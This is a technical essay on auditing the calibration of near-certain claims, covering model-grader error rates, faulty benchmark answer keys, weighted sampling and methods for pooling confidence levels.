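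Model graders in recent studies have had values of a well above 0.01. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of answers to legal questions. But it rejected 15 percent of the answers the humans accepted, often because they were correct but not specific enough, and passed 3 percent of those the humans rejected. *PanCanBench* (2026) used GPT-5 to find factual errors in answers about pancreatic cancer and measured a false-positive rate of 5.8 percent and a false-negative rate of 3.2 percent. With that grader, a calibrated source stating 99.9 percent would appear to be wrong 59 times as often as it actually is.

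Even much better graders need their verdicts rechecked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared two strong model graders on 4,160 answers to factual questions and found that they agreed on 98.2 percent. At least one grader is wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates must average at least 0.9 percent. The rate is probably lower for clear verdicts, since most disagreements involved one grader choosing "partially correct" or "other". But auditing claims made with 99.9 percent confidence requires a grading error rate far below 0.1 percent.

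Harder questions are also harder to grade. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) used two model graders to score five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. For one of the models, the gap between the two graders' scores grew from 3.3 percentage points on the easiest problems to 12 on the hardest. Two mathematicians then reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Excluding 14 cases with a faulty problem or reference answer, the older of the two graders was wrong 96.4 percent of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers.

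### Correcting the count or rechecking the errors

If a and b are known, the auditor can solve the formula for the actual error rate:

e = (observed error rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in a and b. It works well when errors are common but is nearly useless for near-certain claims. Suppose a grader flags 1.1 percent of a large sample and rejects ten of 1,000 test claims known to be true. The best estimate of a is 1 percent, but anything from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent is plausible. The actual error rate could then be from zero to about 0.6 percent, which is too wide a range to confirm or rule out a stated rate of 0.1 percent.

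*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out two more weaknesses. The correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because 1 − a − b is then close to zero. Also, an auditor who measures a and b on one model's answers and reuses them for another must assume they stay the same. Ballon and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that assumption, because changing the grader shifted some models' scores much more than others'.

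Rechecking every flagged claim is a better solution. Suppose a source makes 10,000 claims with 99.9 percent confidence and ten are false. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of true claims (a = 0.01) and misses 10 percent of false ones (b = 0.1) flags about 109 claims, of which nine are false. If an expert rechecks those 109, about 1 percent of the total, and makes no mistakes, the expert removes the 100 or so false alarms. The observed error rate is then e(1 − b), or 0.0009, where e is the true error rate.

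A first-stage grader can therefore raise many false alarms as long as it misses few errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a panel of models on 500 translated passages from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel caught 97.4 percent of the errors a human had marked, but only 64.5 percent of the passages it flagged contained one. That many false alarms would make the panel a poor final grader, but it would still be useful as a filter.

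Rechecking flagged claims does nothing about b, because the missed errors are among the claims the grader passed. The auditor should also recheck a random sample of those. If 1.5 percent of the passed claims are false, 300 rechecks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. But if 300 rechecks find no errors, the auditor can conclude only that at most 1 percent of the passed claims are false, which is ten times the stated rate in this example. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 rechecks, as many as an audit without the grader would need.

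An easier way to put an upper bound on b is to test the grader on claims already known to be false. If it catches all of 59 such claims, b is at most 5 percent, and the auditor can divide the number of confirmed errors by 0.95 to allow for those the grader may have missed. The test claims must be as hard to recognise as the source's own errors, because crude inventions would make the grader look better than it is.

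Human graders miss errors too. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had one annotator check part of a set of difficult images without seeing the official labels. The annotator's answers implied that 41 percent of the labels were wrong. Correcting for errors the annotator was likely to miss raised the estimate to 57 percent.

Some claims will remain undecided even after careful review, so the auditor should report two error rates, one that counts these claims as true and one that counts them as false. With one error and five undecided claims in 1,000, the observed rate is between 0.1 and 0.6 percent. That range may be too wide for a verdict, but dropping the undecided claims would hide that uncertainty.

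### Wrong answer keys

Many audits grade answers by comparing them with a stored answer key. If the key is wrong, a true claim counts as an error, which raises *a*, and a false claim that matches the key passes, which raises *b*.

Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 expert-level questions, contains many such faults. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, could confirm only 668 questions as originally published. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Those figures do not mean that 1,143 answers were wrong, since some faults were in the question or the explanation. Estimates of wrong answers are lower:

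- The research company FutureHouse put the share at about 30 percent in chemistry and biology, as reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, then ran its own check and found 18 percent.
- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer in 16 of 99 physics questions.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how far publishers can underestimate their own mistakes. Epoch AI, which maintains it, originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems were faulty, and repeated that figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its June update, described in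 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

The more accurate the source, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 1 percent of questions and the source for 0.1 percent, the key causes about ten in every eleven apparent errors. Guo measured this on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition that people have relabelled twice. The original labels were wrong for 11.1 percent of all the images, and for 61 percent of those where all 66 of Guo's main classifiers disagreed with the original label.

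Disagreement between models and the answer key can help an auditor find faults in the key, but how well this works varies. Land and Bikel looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to match the key than weaker ones. Strong AI models judged the key's answer wrong or debatable on 81 percent of the flagged questions, compared with 3 percent of the rest. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong in only 23.8 percent of the flagged cases checked and right in 65.4 percent.

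The result also depends on how strict the reviewer is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three AI models to review human judgements about which of two chatbot replies was better. One model marked 191 of the judgements as wrong. At least two of the three marked 118 as wrong, and all three marked only 38.

If the auditor corrects the key only where a source disagrees with it, the source's score can rise but never fall. The auditor should also review a sample of answers that match the key, because the source and the key may share a mistake.

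### Audits without ground truth

Graders and keys make mistakes, but Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that no method can establish calibration by replacing them with evidence from the model itself, such as its answers when asked again or its internal probabilities.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims at 99 percent confidence. In the first world ten are false, and in the second 500 are. Everything else is the same, including the questions, the answers, the stated confidences and the model's internal workings. A method that uses only what the two worlds share must give the same estimate of the gap between confidence and accuracy in both. That gap is zero in the first world and 0.49 in the second, so the estimate is off by at least 0.245 in one of them.

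Wang makes the second world as extreme as possible and concludes that the worst-case error in estimating the expected calibration error is at least 0.5. This lower bound is smaller if the gap between accuracy and confidence can change only slowly with confidence. The printed proof mistakenly places accuracy in the second world above confidence by as much as 1, which would give a probability greater than 1. Placing accuracy below confidence fixes the argument but lowers the bound to 0.495 for claims made at 99 percent confidence.

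Wang applies the result to AI judges of any capability that see only the questions and answers. This goes too far if it means such judges provide no evidence. The theorem allows any relation between the text of a claim and its truth, but a judge may have a lot of information about that relation. If half of the assistant's claims were false statements about capital cities, a judge with knowledge of geography would detect this. A calculator can likewise find errors in arithmetic without an answer key. Wang describes the theorem as a worst-case bound, and it has little bearing on judges with relevant knowledge.

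A judge's verdicts are more useful when its error rates are known. A judge with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 would flag about 19 claims in the first world and 455 in the second, so the auditor could easily tell the two worlds apart. But if a and b were unknown, 455 flags could also come from a calibrated source and a judge that rejects almost half of all true claims. Someone has to measure a and b on claims whose truth they have established in another way, but a few hundred of these may be enough to interpret verdicts on many thousands.

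Such a judge can detect gross overconfidence but not small differences in error rate near certainty. In 10,000 claims, it would flag about 109 at an actual error rate of 0.1 percent and about 118 at 0.2 percent, but chance alone moves the count by about ten in either direction.

Wang also reports that in most of the model and benchmark pairs tested, confidence was not significantly correlated with the size of the calibration gap. This is weak support for the theorem because the tests compared only a few confidence bins. In one test, even a correlation of −0.5 had a p-value of 0.67.

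### Judges that share the source's mistakes

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the source. Suppose a source makes 10,000 claims at 99.9 percent and 100 are false, ten times the expected number. Ninety of these are popular misconceptions that the judge also accepts, and it catches nine of the other ten. The auditor confirms nine errors, close to the expected ten, and concludes that the source is calibrated. The judge may have missed only 10 percent of ordinary falsehoods in tests, but it missed 91 percent of this source's errors.

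Near-certain claims are especially vulnerable to this. A model may be confident in a falsehood because its training data repeated it, and a judge trained on similar data has probably learned it too. Guo found some evidence that AI judges overlook errors that people can see. On a sample of images from another benchmark, one person's labels implied that 10 percent of the official labels were wrong. Two AI judges put the figure at only 4 percent and missed most of the errors the person had found.

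A source can also make the same mistakes as the answer key. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a system that scores chatbot replies, agreed with wrong benchmark labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges that each miss 10 percent of errors would all miss the same error only 0.1 percent of the time. If they share misconceptions, that rate could be as high as 10 percent. It is better to give the judge evidence from outside the models, such as source documents or the result of a calculation, and to measure b on confident errors that people have already found in the source's own answers.

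### Checking where errors are likely

A random sample of claims made with 99.9 percent confidence consists almost entirely of true claims. An auditor can find more errors with the same number of checks by concentrating on risky claims, such as those on which a second model disagrees. The raw share of errors in such a sample is not a valid estimate of the error rate in the whole population, so the auditor has to correct for the selection.

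The correction gives each sampled claim a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection. A claim with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 claims. The error ratio is then

Σ (error / probability of selection) / Σ (stated error rate)

where the error is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. The first sum covers the sampled claims. The second covers the whole population, so the auditor knows it exactly without checking anything. The estimate is right on average because a false claim with a 1 in 20 chance of selection contributes 20 one time in 20 and nothing otherwise.

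Suppose a source makes 100,000 claims at 99.9 percent, so the auditor expects 100 errors. A second model agrees with 90,000 of them and disputes 10,000. The auditor checks 500 from each group:

| Group | Claims | Checked | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 12 | 240 |
| Agreed | 90,000 | 500 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 12 | 240 |

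The estimated error ratio is 2.4. The lower 95 percent bound for the disputed group alone is about 138 errors, more than the 100 expected in the whole population, so the auditor can report overconfidence. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims would have contained only two or three errors on average, and the test from the previous section would have missed the overconfidence about three-quarters of the time.

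The same audit could not have shown that the source is safe, because 500 error-free checks in the agreed group are consistent with an error rate as high as 0.6 percent there, or about 540 errors. Concentrating on risky claims is an efficient way to prove overconfidence, but proving that a source is safe requires many checks of the claims that look safe. The most precise estimate comes from dividing the checks in proportion to each group's size times the square root of its error rate. If the auditor guesses error rates of 2 percent for the risky group and 0.02 percent for the agreed group, the best division is close to the equal one in the table.

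One heavily weighted error can change the result substantially. If a single claim in the agreed group had been false, or had been wrongly graded as false, it would have added 180 errors to the estimate and raised the error ratio from 2.4 to 4.2. With a = 0.01, the grader would wrongly flag about five of the 500 agreed claims, adding about 900 errors to the estimate. The auditor should therefore recheck the errors with the largest weights first and report the estimate with and without them.

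Rechecking all flagged claims and a sample of the passed ones also produces a weighted sample. In the example above, each of the 300 passed claims that were rechecked represents about 33 of the 9,891 that the grader passed. One error among those 300 would raise the estimated number of errors from nine to 42, when ten were expected.

Dobi and colleagues use a finer version of this method every day. They select each piece of content with a probability that depends on its view count and a risk score from another model. This probability has a small minimum, so all content is eligible, even if it has no score. The score affects only which items they check, not the verdict, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. They also look for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted items and send those items to experts.

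To track how much precision unequal weights cost, they calculate an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the two groups in the table this gives about 610, but the implied loss of almost 40 percent of the checks is overstated. The formula assumes that errors are equally common at every weight, and here they were concentrated where the weights were small. Dobi and colleagues therefore also monitor the number of violations found, and treat it as the limiting factor when violations are rare.

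## Pooling confidence levels that hold too few errors

An audit sample usually contains claims at several confidence levels, and each level may have too few errors for the auditor to judge it separately. The auditor can then pool the levels by combining their claims in one calculation. Every pooling method assumes something about how the levels are related, and a wrong assumption can hide the miscalibration the auditor is looking for.

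The examples below use one sample of 6,500 independent claims, on which a calibrated source would average five errors. The table shows two possible results. The "even" result has too many errors at every confidence level, and the "top-heavy" result has the excess at 99.99 percent. Each probability is the chance that a calibrated source would make at least that many errors.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Expected errors | Errors, even result | Probability | Errors, top-heavy result | Probability |
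|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 2 | 4 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 300 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Total | 6,500 | 5 | 11 | 0.014 | 5 | 0.56 |

In the even result, no single level gives significant evidence of overconfidence at the usual 5 percent threshold, but the total number of errors does. In the top-heavy result, the total equals the expected number, although the source made eight times as many errors as expected at the 99.99 percent level.

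### Comparing the totals

The simplest way to pool confidence levels is to add up the observed errors, add up the expected errors and compare the two totals. The auditor can use the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, to find the probability of the observed total, even though the claims have different stated error rates. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, makes the same simplification for bank loans. When there are many loans and each is unlikely to fail, the number of failures has nearly the same distribution whether or not the risks are equal.

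For the even result, the error ratio is 11/5 = 2.2, with 95 percent bounds of 1.2 and 3.6. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends reporting this ratio with a confidence interval for the whole data set and, ideally, for important subgroups.

The total is most useful when a source is overconfident to a similar degree at every level. Suppose every actual error rate is double the stated one. An auditor who reports overconfidence when the total is ten or more errors will detect it 54 percent of the time, and will wrongly report it in 3 percent of audits of calibrated sources. A test of any single level, with false alarms held to 5 percent, would detect it at most 21 percent of the time.

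The total is much less useful when the source is overconfident only at the highest level. The claims at 99 and 99.5 percent make up 8 percent of the sample but account for 70 percent of the expected errors, so they largely determine the total. If the source errs ten times too often at 99.99 percent and is calibrated elsewhere, a test of the total detects this 48 percent of the time. A test of the 99.99 percent level alone, which reports overconfidence at three or more errors, detects it 88 percent of the time.

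Some tests that look more sophisticated have the same weakness. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, describe Spiegelhalter's test as one of the most widely used formal tests of calibration. It needs no bins. It multiplies the difference between each outcome and its predicted probability by one minus twice that probability, then sums the results. For error rates of 1 percent or less, this weight is between 0.98 and 1, so the test amounts to comparing the total number of errors with the total predicted. Its score is 2.7 standard deviations for the even result and almost exactly zero for the top-heavy one.

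### Merging neighbouring levels

An auditor who wants to judge parts of the scale separately can merge levels only as far as necessary. The auditor starts with narrow bins spaced by odds, with boundaries such as 100 to 1, 300 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Working down from the highest confidence, the auditor merges each bin with the one below it until the merged bin has about five expected errors, then starts a new one. The expected errors depend only on the stated confidences, so the auditor can merge the bins before grading any claims.

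The whole sample has only five expected errors, so all four levels go into one bin, and the method just compares totals. With three times as many claims at every level, the expected errors would be 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5. Merging the top two levels would then give three bins with 6, 4.5 and 4.5. The auditor would need 50,000 claims at the 99.99 percent level to judge it by itself under this rule.

Near certainty, bins should have similar numbers of expected errors, and other ways of forming them work poorly. Bins of equal width would have to be extremely narrow to separate 99.9 from 99.99 percent. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. But dividing this sample into five groups of 1,300 claims each would put 4.3 expected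 errors in the lowest-confidence group and only 0.13 in each of the top three.

The target of five comes from the chi-square test, which auditors often use to combine bins. The best-known version is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts predictions into ten groups and adds up

(observed − expected)² / [n × p × (1 − p)]

where n is the number of predictions in a group and p is their average predicted probability. The test then compares the sum with a chi-square distribution, an approximation that fails when few errors are expected. For four errors at 99.99 percent, it gives a probability of less than one in a million, when the correct figure is about one in 570. For 11 errors with five expected, it gives 0.007 instead of 0.014, which is inaccurate but not absurd. Exact Poisson probabilities avoid the problem. Five expected errors also give little power, as the 54 percent chance of catching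 a doubled error rate shows, so an auditor who can afford larger bins should use them.

Even with exact probabilities, the choice of bins can change the audit's result. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that this choice lets an analyst fudge the results, deliberately or not. A binning rule based on expected errors removes most of that freedom. However, overconfidence at one level can still offset underconfidence at another within a merged bin, where the lower confidence level usually contributes most of the expected errors.

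### Using lower levels to bound the error rate at higher ones

Banks have a similar problem with their safest borrowers, who may go years without a default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, developed a method that assumes only that borrowers with a better credit grade are never riskier than those with a worse one.

In Pluto and Tasche's example, 100 borrowers have the best grade, A, 400 have B and 300 have C. None has defaulted. To find the highest plausible default rate for grade A, they consider the worst case that the ranking allows, in which A is as risky as B and C. All 800 borrowers then have the same default rate, and the zero-error bound is 0.37 percent. For grade B, the worst case is that B is as risky as C. Grade A cannot be included because it may be safer than B, so the bound is based on 700 borrowers and is 0.43 percent.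 The bound for grade C uses only its own 300 borrowers and is 0.99 percent. Pooling lowers the bound most for grade A, whose 100 borrowers alone would have given 2.95 percent.

The same method works when there are some defaults. Suppose A has no defaults, B has two and C has one. The bound for A is then calculated from all three defaults among the 800 borrowers and is 0.97 percent. The bounds for B and C are 1.10 and 1.57 percent. All three are well above the overall default rate of 0.375 percent, and Pluto and Tasche acknowledge that some bankers may find this too conservative. They suggest multiplying the bounds by a common factor so that their average, weighted by the number of borrowers, equals the bound for the whole portfolio. This lowers them to 0.74, 0.84 and 1.22 percent, but they are then no longer 95 percent bounds for the individual grades.

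An auditor can treat confidence levels as grades. For each level, the table gives two upper 95 percent bounds on the actual error rate, one computed from that level alone and one from that level pooled with all lower levels.

| Stated confidence | Even result, level alone | Even result, with lower levels | Top-heavy result, level alone | Top-heavy result, with lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
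| 99% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 99.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.99% | 0.60% |
| 99.9% | 0.63% | 1.0% | 0.47% | 0.32% |
| 99.99% | 0.13% | 0.28% | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Pooling lowers the bounds in the top-heavy result because the lower levels add 500 claims without any errors. In the even result, it more than doubles the bound at 99.99 percent because the lower levels have higher error rates, as expected at lower confidence. Pooling helps most when the top level has few claims and the levels below it have hardly any errors. In this sample the top level is the largest, so even with no errors at all, pooling would lower its bound only from 0.060 to 0.046 percent, which is still almost five times the stated rate.

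The ranking assumption can also be wrong. In the forecasting tournament that Moore and colleagues studied, forecasts made with complete certainty came true less often than those made at 95 percent. Judging the top level by results at the 95 percent level would have made it look more reliable than it was.

Errors that occur together weaken the bounds further. Pluto and Tasche's bound for grade A in the example without defaults rises from 0.37 to 1.31 percent with the minimum correlation that banking rules prescribed for corporate loans. The bounds also depend heavily on the confidence level. For one default among 1,000 independent borrowers, Tasche calculates a bound of 0.47 percent at 95 percent confidence but only 0.17 percent at 50 percent confidence. He later proposed a Bayesian estimate that avoids choosing a confidence level by treating all default rates as equally likely beforehand.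 Its average in this case is about 0.2 percent.

Pluto and Tasche doubted that their method would add much when checking existing estimates, since a reasonable estimate normally lies well below the upper bound. This is also true in an audit, where a high bound means that the data cannot rule out a high error rate but is not evidence of overconfidence.

### Calibration regression

Calibration regression fits a straight line to the relationship between stated and actual log-odds:

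log-odds that a claim is true = a + b × log-odds of the stated confidence

The statistician David Cox proposed this approach in 1958. A calibrated source has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Near certainty, the equation is almost the same as

actual error rate = exp(−a) × (stated error rate)^b

The error ratio is therefore exp(−a) at every level if the slope is 1, but it grows as confidence rises if the slope is below 1. If the slope is 0.8, each additional nine of confidence multiplies it by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

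*Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) sets out three tests based on this line. The first is of the intercept and slope together, the second is of the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, and the third is of the slope with the intercept free to vary. For the even result, fixing the slope at 1 gives an intercept of about −0.8, which corresponds to the error ratio of 2.2, and a p-value of about 0.02. Testing both together gives a p-value of about 0.05, because the extra parameter reduces the test's power. The estimated slope is 0.87, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.2, so there is no sign that the overconfidence changes with the confidence level.

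When the regression estimates both parameters, the intercept for the even result is almost exactly 0. This is very weak evidence of good calibration, because the intercept applies at 50 percent confidence, where the log-odds are zero, and the sample has no claims near there. Auditors should judge the overall level from the fit with the slope fixed at 1.

The slope is what reveals the top-heavy result. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is 0, as the equal totals imply. But the fitted slope is about −0.15, which means that claims at higher confidence were no safer. With so few errors it is better to calculate the probability exactly. If the levels were equally well calibrated, each of the five errors would have a 10 percent chance of falling at 99.99 percent and a 20 percent chance of falling at 99.9 percent. The chance of a pattern at least as top-heavy as this one is

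0.1^5 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.1^4 = 0.00011

or about one in 9,000. This is stronger evidence than the four errors at 99.99 percent provide alone, because it also takes account of the missing errors at the lower levels.

The regression becomes risky when an auditor fits it to claims around 90 percent, where errors are plentiful, and extends the line to 99.99 percent. Suppose a source is calibrated at 90 percent and its slope is 0.9, give or take 0.2. Even if the line stays straight, the predicted error ratio at 99.99 percent is 2 but could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8.

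A line fitted at lower confidence levels often won't hold at higher ones. Suppose an otherwise calibrated source misreads some questions, which adds 0.5 percentage points to its error rate at every level. It then errs 10.5 percent of the time at 90 percent confidence and 5.5 percent of the time at 95. A line through these two points in log-odds has a slope of 0.94 and predicts an error rate of 0.016 percent at 99.99 percent confidence. The actual rate would be 0.51 percent, about 30 times the prediction and 51 times the stated rate. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe a test that replaces the line with a flexible curve, but it can reveal bends only within the range of the data.

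Having very few errors also makes the estimates unstable. If there are none, the regression has no finite solution. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports inflated and highly variable slopes for a medical model that separated patients with and without the outcome almost perfectly. The even result has only 11 errors, far fewer than the 100 events that medical rules of thumb call for.

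A Bayesian version can mislead for the same reason. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use the same line to calculate the probability that a source is calibrated. Starting from even odds, their formula gives 99.7 percent for the even result and about 70 percent for the top-heavy one. The formula penalises the alternative, a line with a free intercept and slope, by an amount that grows with the number of predictions. That number is 6,500 here, although nearly all the information comes from the 11 errors. Using 11 instead would lower the probability for the even result to about 37 percent. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, and a sample with 11 errors is effectively small.

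### Isotonic regression, partial pooling and cumulative plots

Like Pluto and Tasche's method, isotonic regression assumes only that error rates do not rise with confidence, but it produces estimates instead of bounds. It merges any level that has a higher observed error rate than the level below it with that lower level, and repeats this until no such pair remains. Isotonic regression changes nothing in the even result, where error rates already fall from 2 percent to 0.04 percent as confidence rises. In the top-heavy result, it merges all four levels into one with an error rate of 0.077 percent.

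In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022), Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues use the same assumption to draw a confidence band around the whole calibration curve. They calculate upper and lower bounds for every run of neighbouring levels and keep the tightest. To allow for this choice, they lower the permitted chance of error for each bound. Four levels form ten runs and so give 20 bounds, each with a permitted chance of error of 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent.

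For the top-heavy result, the lower bound at the 99.99 percent level is an error rate of 0.011 percent, just above the stated 0.01 percent, so the band rules out calibration. The totals don't reveal this failure. For the even result, the band includes the stated rate at every level, so it doesn't reveal the failure that shows up in the totals. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that usefully narrow bands require at least 5,000 observations.

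A hierarchical model pools levels partially. It assumes that their error ratios differ but come from a common distribution, and it pulls each estimate towards the overall ratio, most strongly where there are few expected errors. In a simple version, the estimate for a level is

(errors + k) / (expected errors + k/R)

where R is the overall error ratio and k controls the strength of the pull. With k = 2, the error ratio at 99.99 percent falls from 4 to 2.8 in the even result and from 8 to 2.4 in the top-heavy one. But with k = 0.5, the second figure would be 4.5, and with k = 10 it would be 1.3. Four levels can hardly show how much error ratios vary, so the auditor has to choose k largely by judgement. Partial pooling is more useful for an auditor who has data on many levels, topics or similar sources.

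Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins by using a cumulative plot. They sort the claims by confidence and plot the running difference between observed and expected outcomes, so a steep stretch of the graph indicates miscalibration. They summarize the graph by its range, the distance from its lowest to its highest point. For a calibrated source, the range averages about 1.6 standard deviations of the total. In the even result, the running excess climbs from zero to six errors, or 2.7 standard deviations. In the top-heavy result, it first falls and then returns to zero, with a range of roughly four errors, or 1.8 standard deviations, which is unremarkable for a calibrated source. The range counts a rise of 3.5 errors the same at every confidence level, even one where the source should have made only half an error.

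### Why a whole calibration curve costs more

Pooling errors across confidence levels lets chance deviations at different levels cancel. Measures such as the expected calibration error add the gaps without their signs, so these deviations accumulate. In this sample, a calibrated source's total differs from the expected five errors by 1.8 on average. The sum of the absolute gaps at the four levels averages 3.4 errors, all due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues found that the usual binned estimate of calibration error is most biased for perfectly calibrated models.

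Wang, whose *The Verification Tax* also contains the result on audits without ground truth, calculates how fast the estimates improve with more data. The formulas use these symbols:

- m is the number of claims checked.
- e is the share of claims that are false.
- L limits how quickly the gap between accuracy and confidence can change. Between two confidence levels, the gap can change by at most L times the difference between them.

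The error in estimating the gap at a single confidence level is of order (e/m)^(1/2), and the error in estimating the expected calibration error over a range of levels is of order (Le/m)^(1/3).

The cube root comes from the choice of the number of bins. With B equal bins, the gap can vary by about L/B within each bin, which blurs the estimate. Each bin has about m/B claims, so its chance error is about (eB/m)^(1/2). More bins reduce the blurring but increase the chance error. The two are equal when B = (L²m/e)^(1/3), and both are then (Le/m)^(1/3). Wang also proves that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

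Halving the estimation error therefore takes four times as many claims for one level and eight times as many for the curve. The difference grows as wrong claims become rarer. The table shows the number of claims needed to estimate the gap to within half the error rate, with L and all unknown constants set to 1.

| Share of claims that are false | One confidence level | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|
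| 10% | 40 | 800 |
| 1% | 400 | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 8 million |

Wang argues that an auditor can reach the faster rate for the whole curve by using earlier results to choose which confidence levels to check. The proposed method uses half the checks to find the direction of the gap at many levels and the rest to measure its size where the direction is clear. But the proof relies on the assumption that the gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range. L doesn't guarantee this, because it only limits how fast the gap changes. A source could have a small gap at every level, and the auditor might never find its direction at any of them. The proof therefore doesn't establish the faster rate for a whole curve, although the rate is sound for a level chosen in advance.

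These formulas give orders of magnitude and cannot serve as significance tests. Wang nevertheless sets L and the constant to 1 and treats the result as a "verification floor" below which claimed improvements are indistinguishable from noise. Typical improvements fall below this floor on seven of 11 AI benchmarks, but would do so on only two if the constant were 0.75.

For the even result, the formula for the curve gives a floor of 0.0064. The measured gap is six excess errors in 6,500 claims, or 0.0009, about one-seventh of the floor. The comparison of totals still finds significant overconfidence because it tests only whether there are more errors overall than the stated confidence levels imply.

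How hard it is to test calibration depends on what the auditor assumes and measures. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *T-Cal* that no test can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite sample if the gap between confidence and accuracy may vary arbitrarily sharply between neighbouring confidence levels. Their test assumes that this gap varies somewhat smoothly. It tries several bin widths and rejects calibration if the gap at any width exceeds a threshold adjusted for the repeated attempts.

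Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, replace the binned error with a distance, roughly the smallest average change to the stated confidences that would make them calibrated. Detecting a distance d takes about 1/d² claims, while detecting an error of the same size with several binned or smoothed versions of the calibration error takes at least about 1/d^2.5. For d = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 claims versus at least 100,000.

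Neither approach is designed for error ratios near certainty. In the top-heavy result, lowering the 5,000 highest confidences from 99.99 to 99.92 percent would make them match the observed errors. Averaged over the sample, this is a change of 0.0005, which would take more than three million claims to detect by the general formula. The exact test of the 99.99 percent level detects the problem with 5,000 claims. The general formula requires more because it has to cover every confidence level, including those near 50 percent, where outcomes vary far more by chance.

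### Choosing the pool before grading

The auditor should choose the pool according to the question:

| Question | Pool |
|---|---|
| Does the source make too many errors overall? | Total observed against total expected errors |
| Is the highest level overconfident? | That level alone |
| Does overconfidence grow with stated confidence? | Slope of the calibration regression |
| How high could the error rate at the top be? | The top level, with lower levels added if the ranking is credible |
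| In which part of the scale does the source fail? | Merged bins with at least five expected errors each, or a confidence band |

An auditor who tries all of these and reports the most striking result will raise too many false alarms. But they can combine two tests by dividing the allowed false-alarm rate between them in advance. For the sample in this section, one such rule is to report overconfidence if there are at least ten errors in total or at least three among the claims made at 99.99 percent. A calibrated source reaches the first limit 3.2 percent of the time and the second 1.4 percent of the time, so the combined false-alarm rate is at most 4.6 percent. The rule detects both the even and the top-heavy result without requiring more claims.

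## What a few confident falsehoods cost under the logarithmic score

An auditor can test one source against its own stated confidences by counting its errors. But the auditor may also have to rank several sources on the same claims, and a developer who trains a model needs a number that changes with every answer. A scoring rule meets both needs by giving each claim a penalty that depends on the stated confidence and on whether the claim is true.

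The log penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the source gave to the actual outcome. For a claim made with confidence c, the penalty is −ln c if the claim is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false. Penalties are measured in nats, and a lower total is better.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if true | Penalty if false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.6 |
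| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 0.00010 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% (wrong one time in a million) | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

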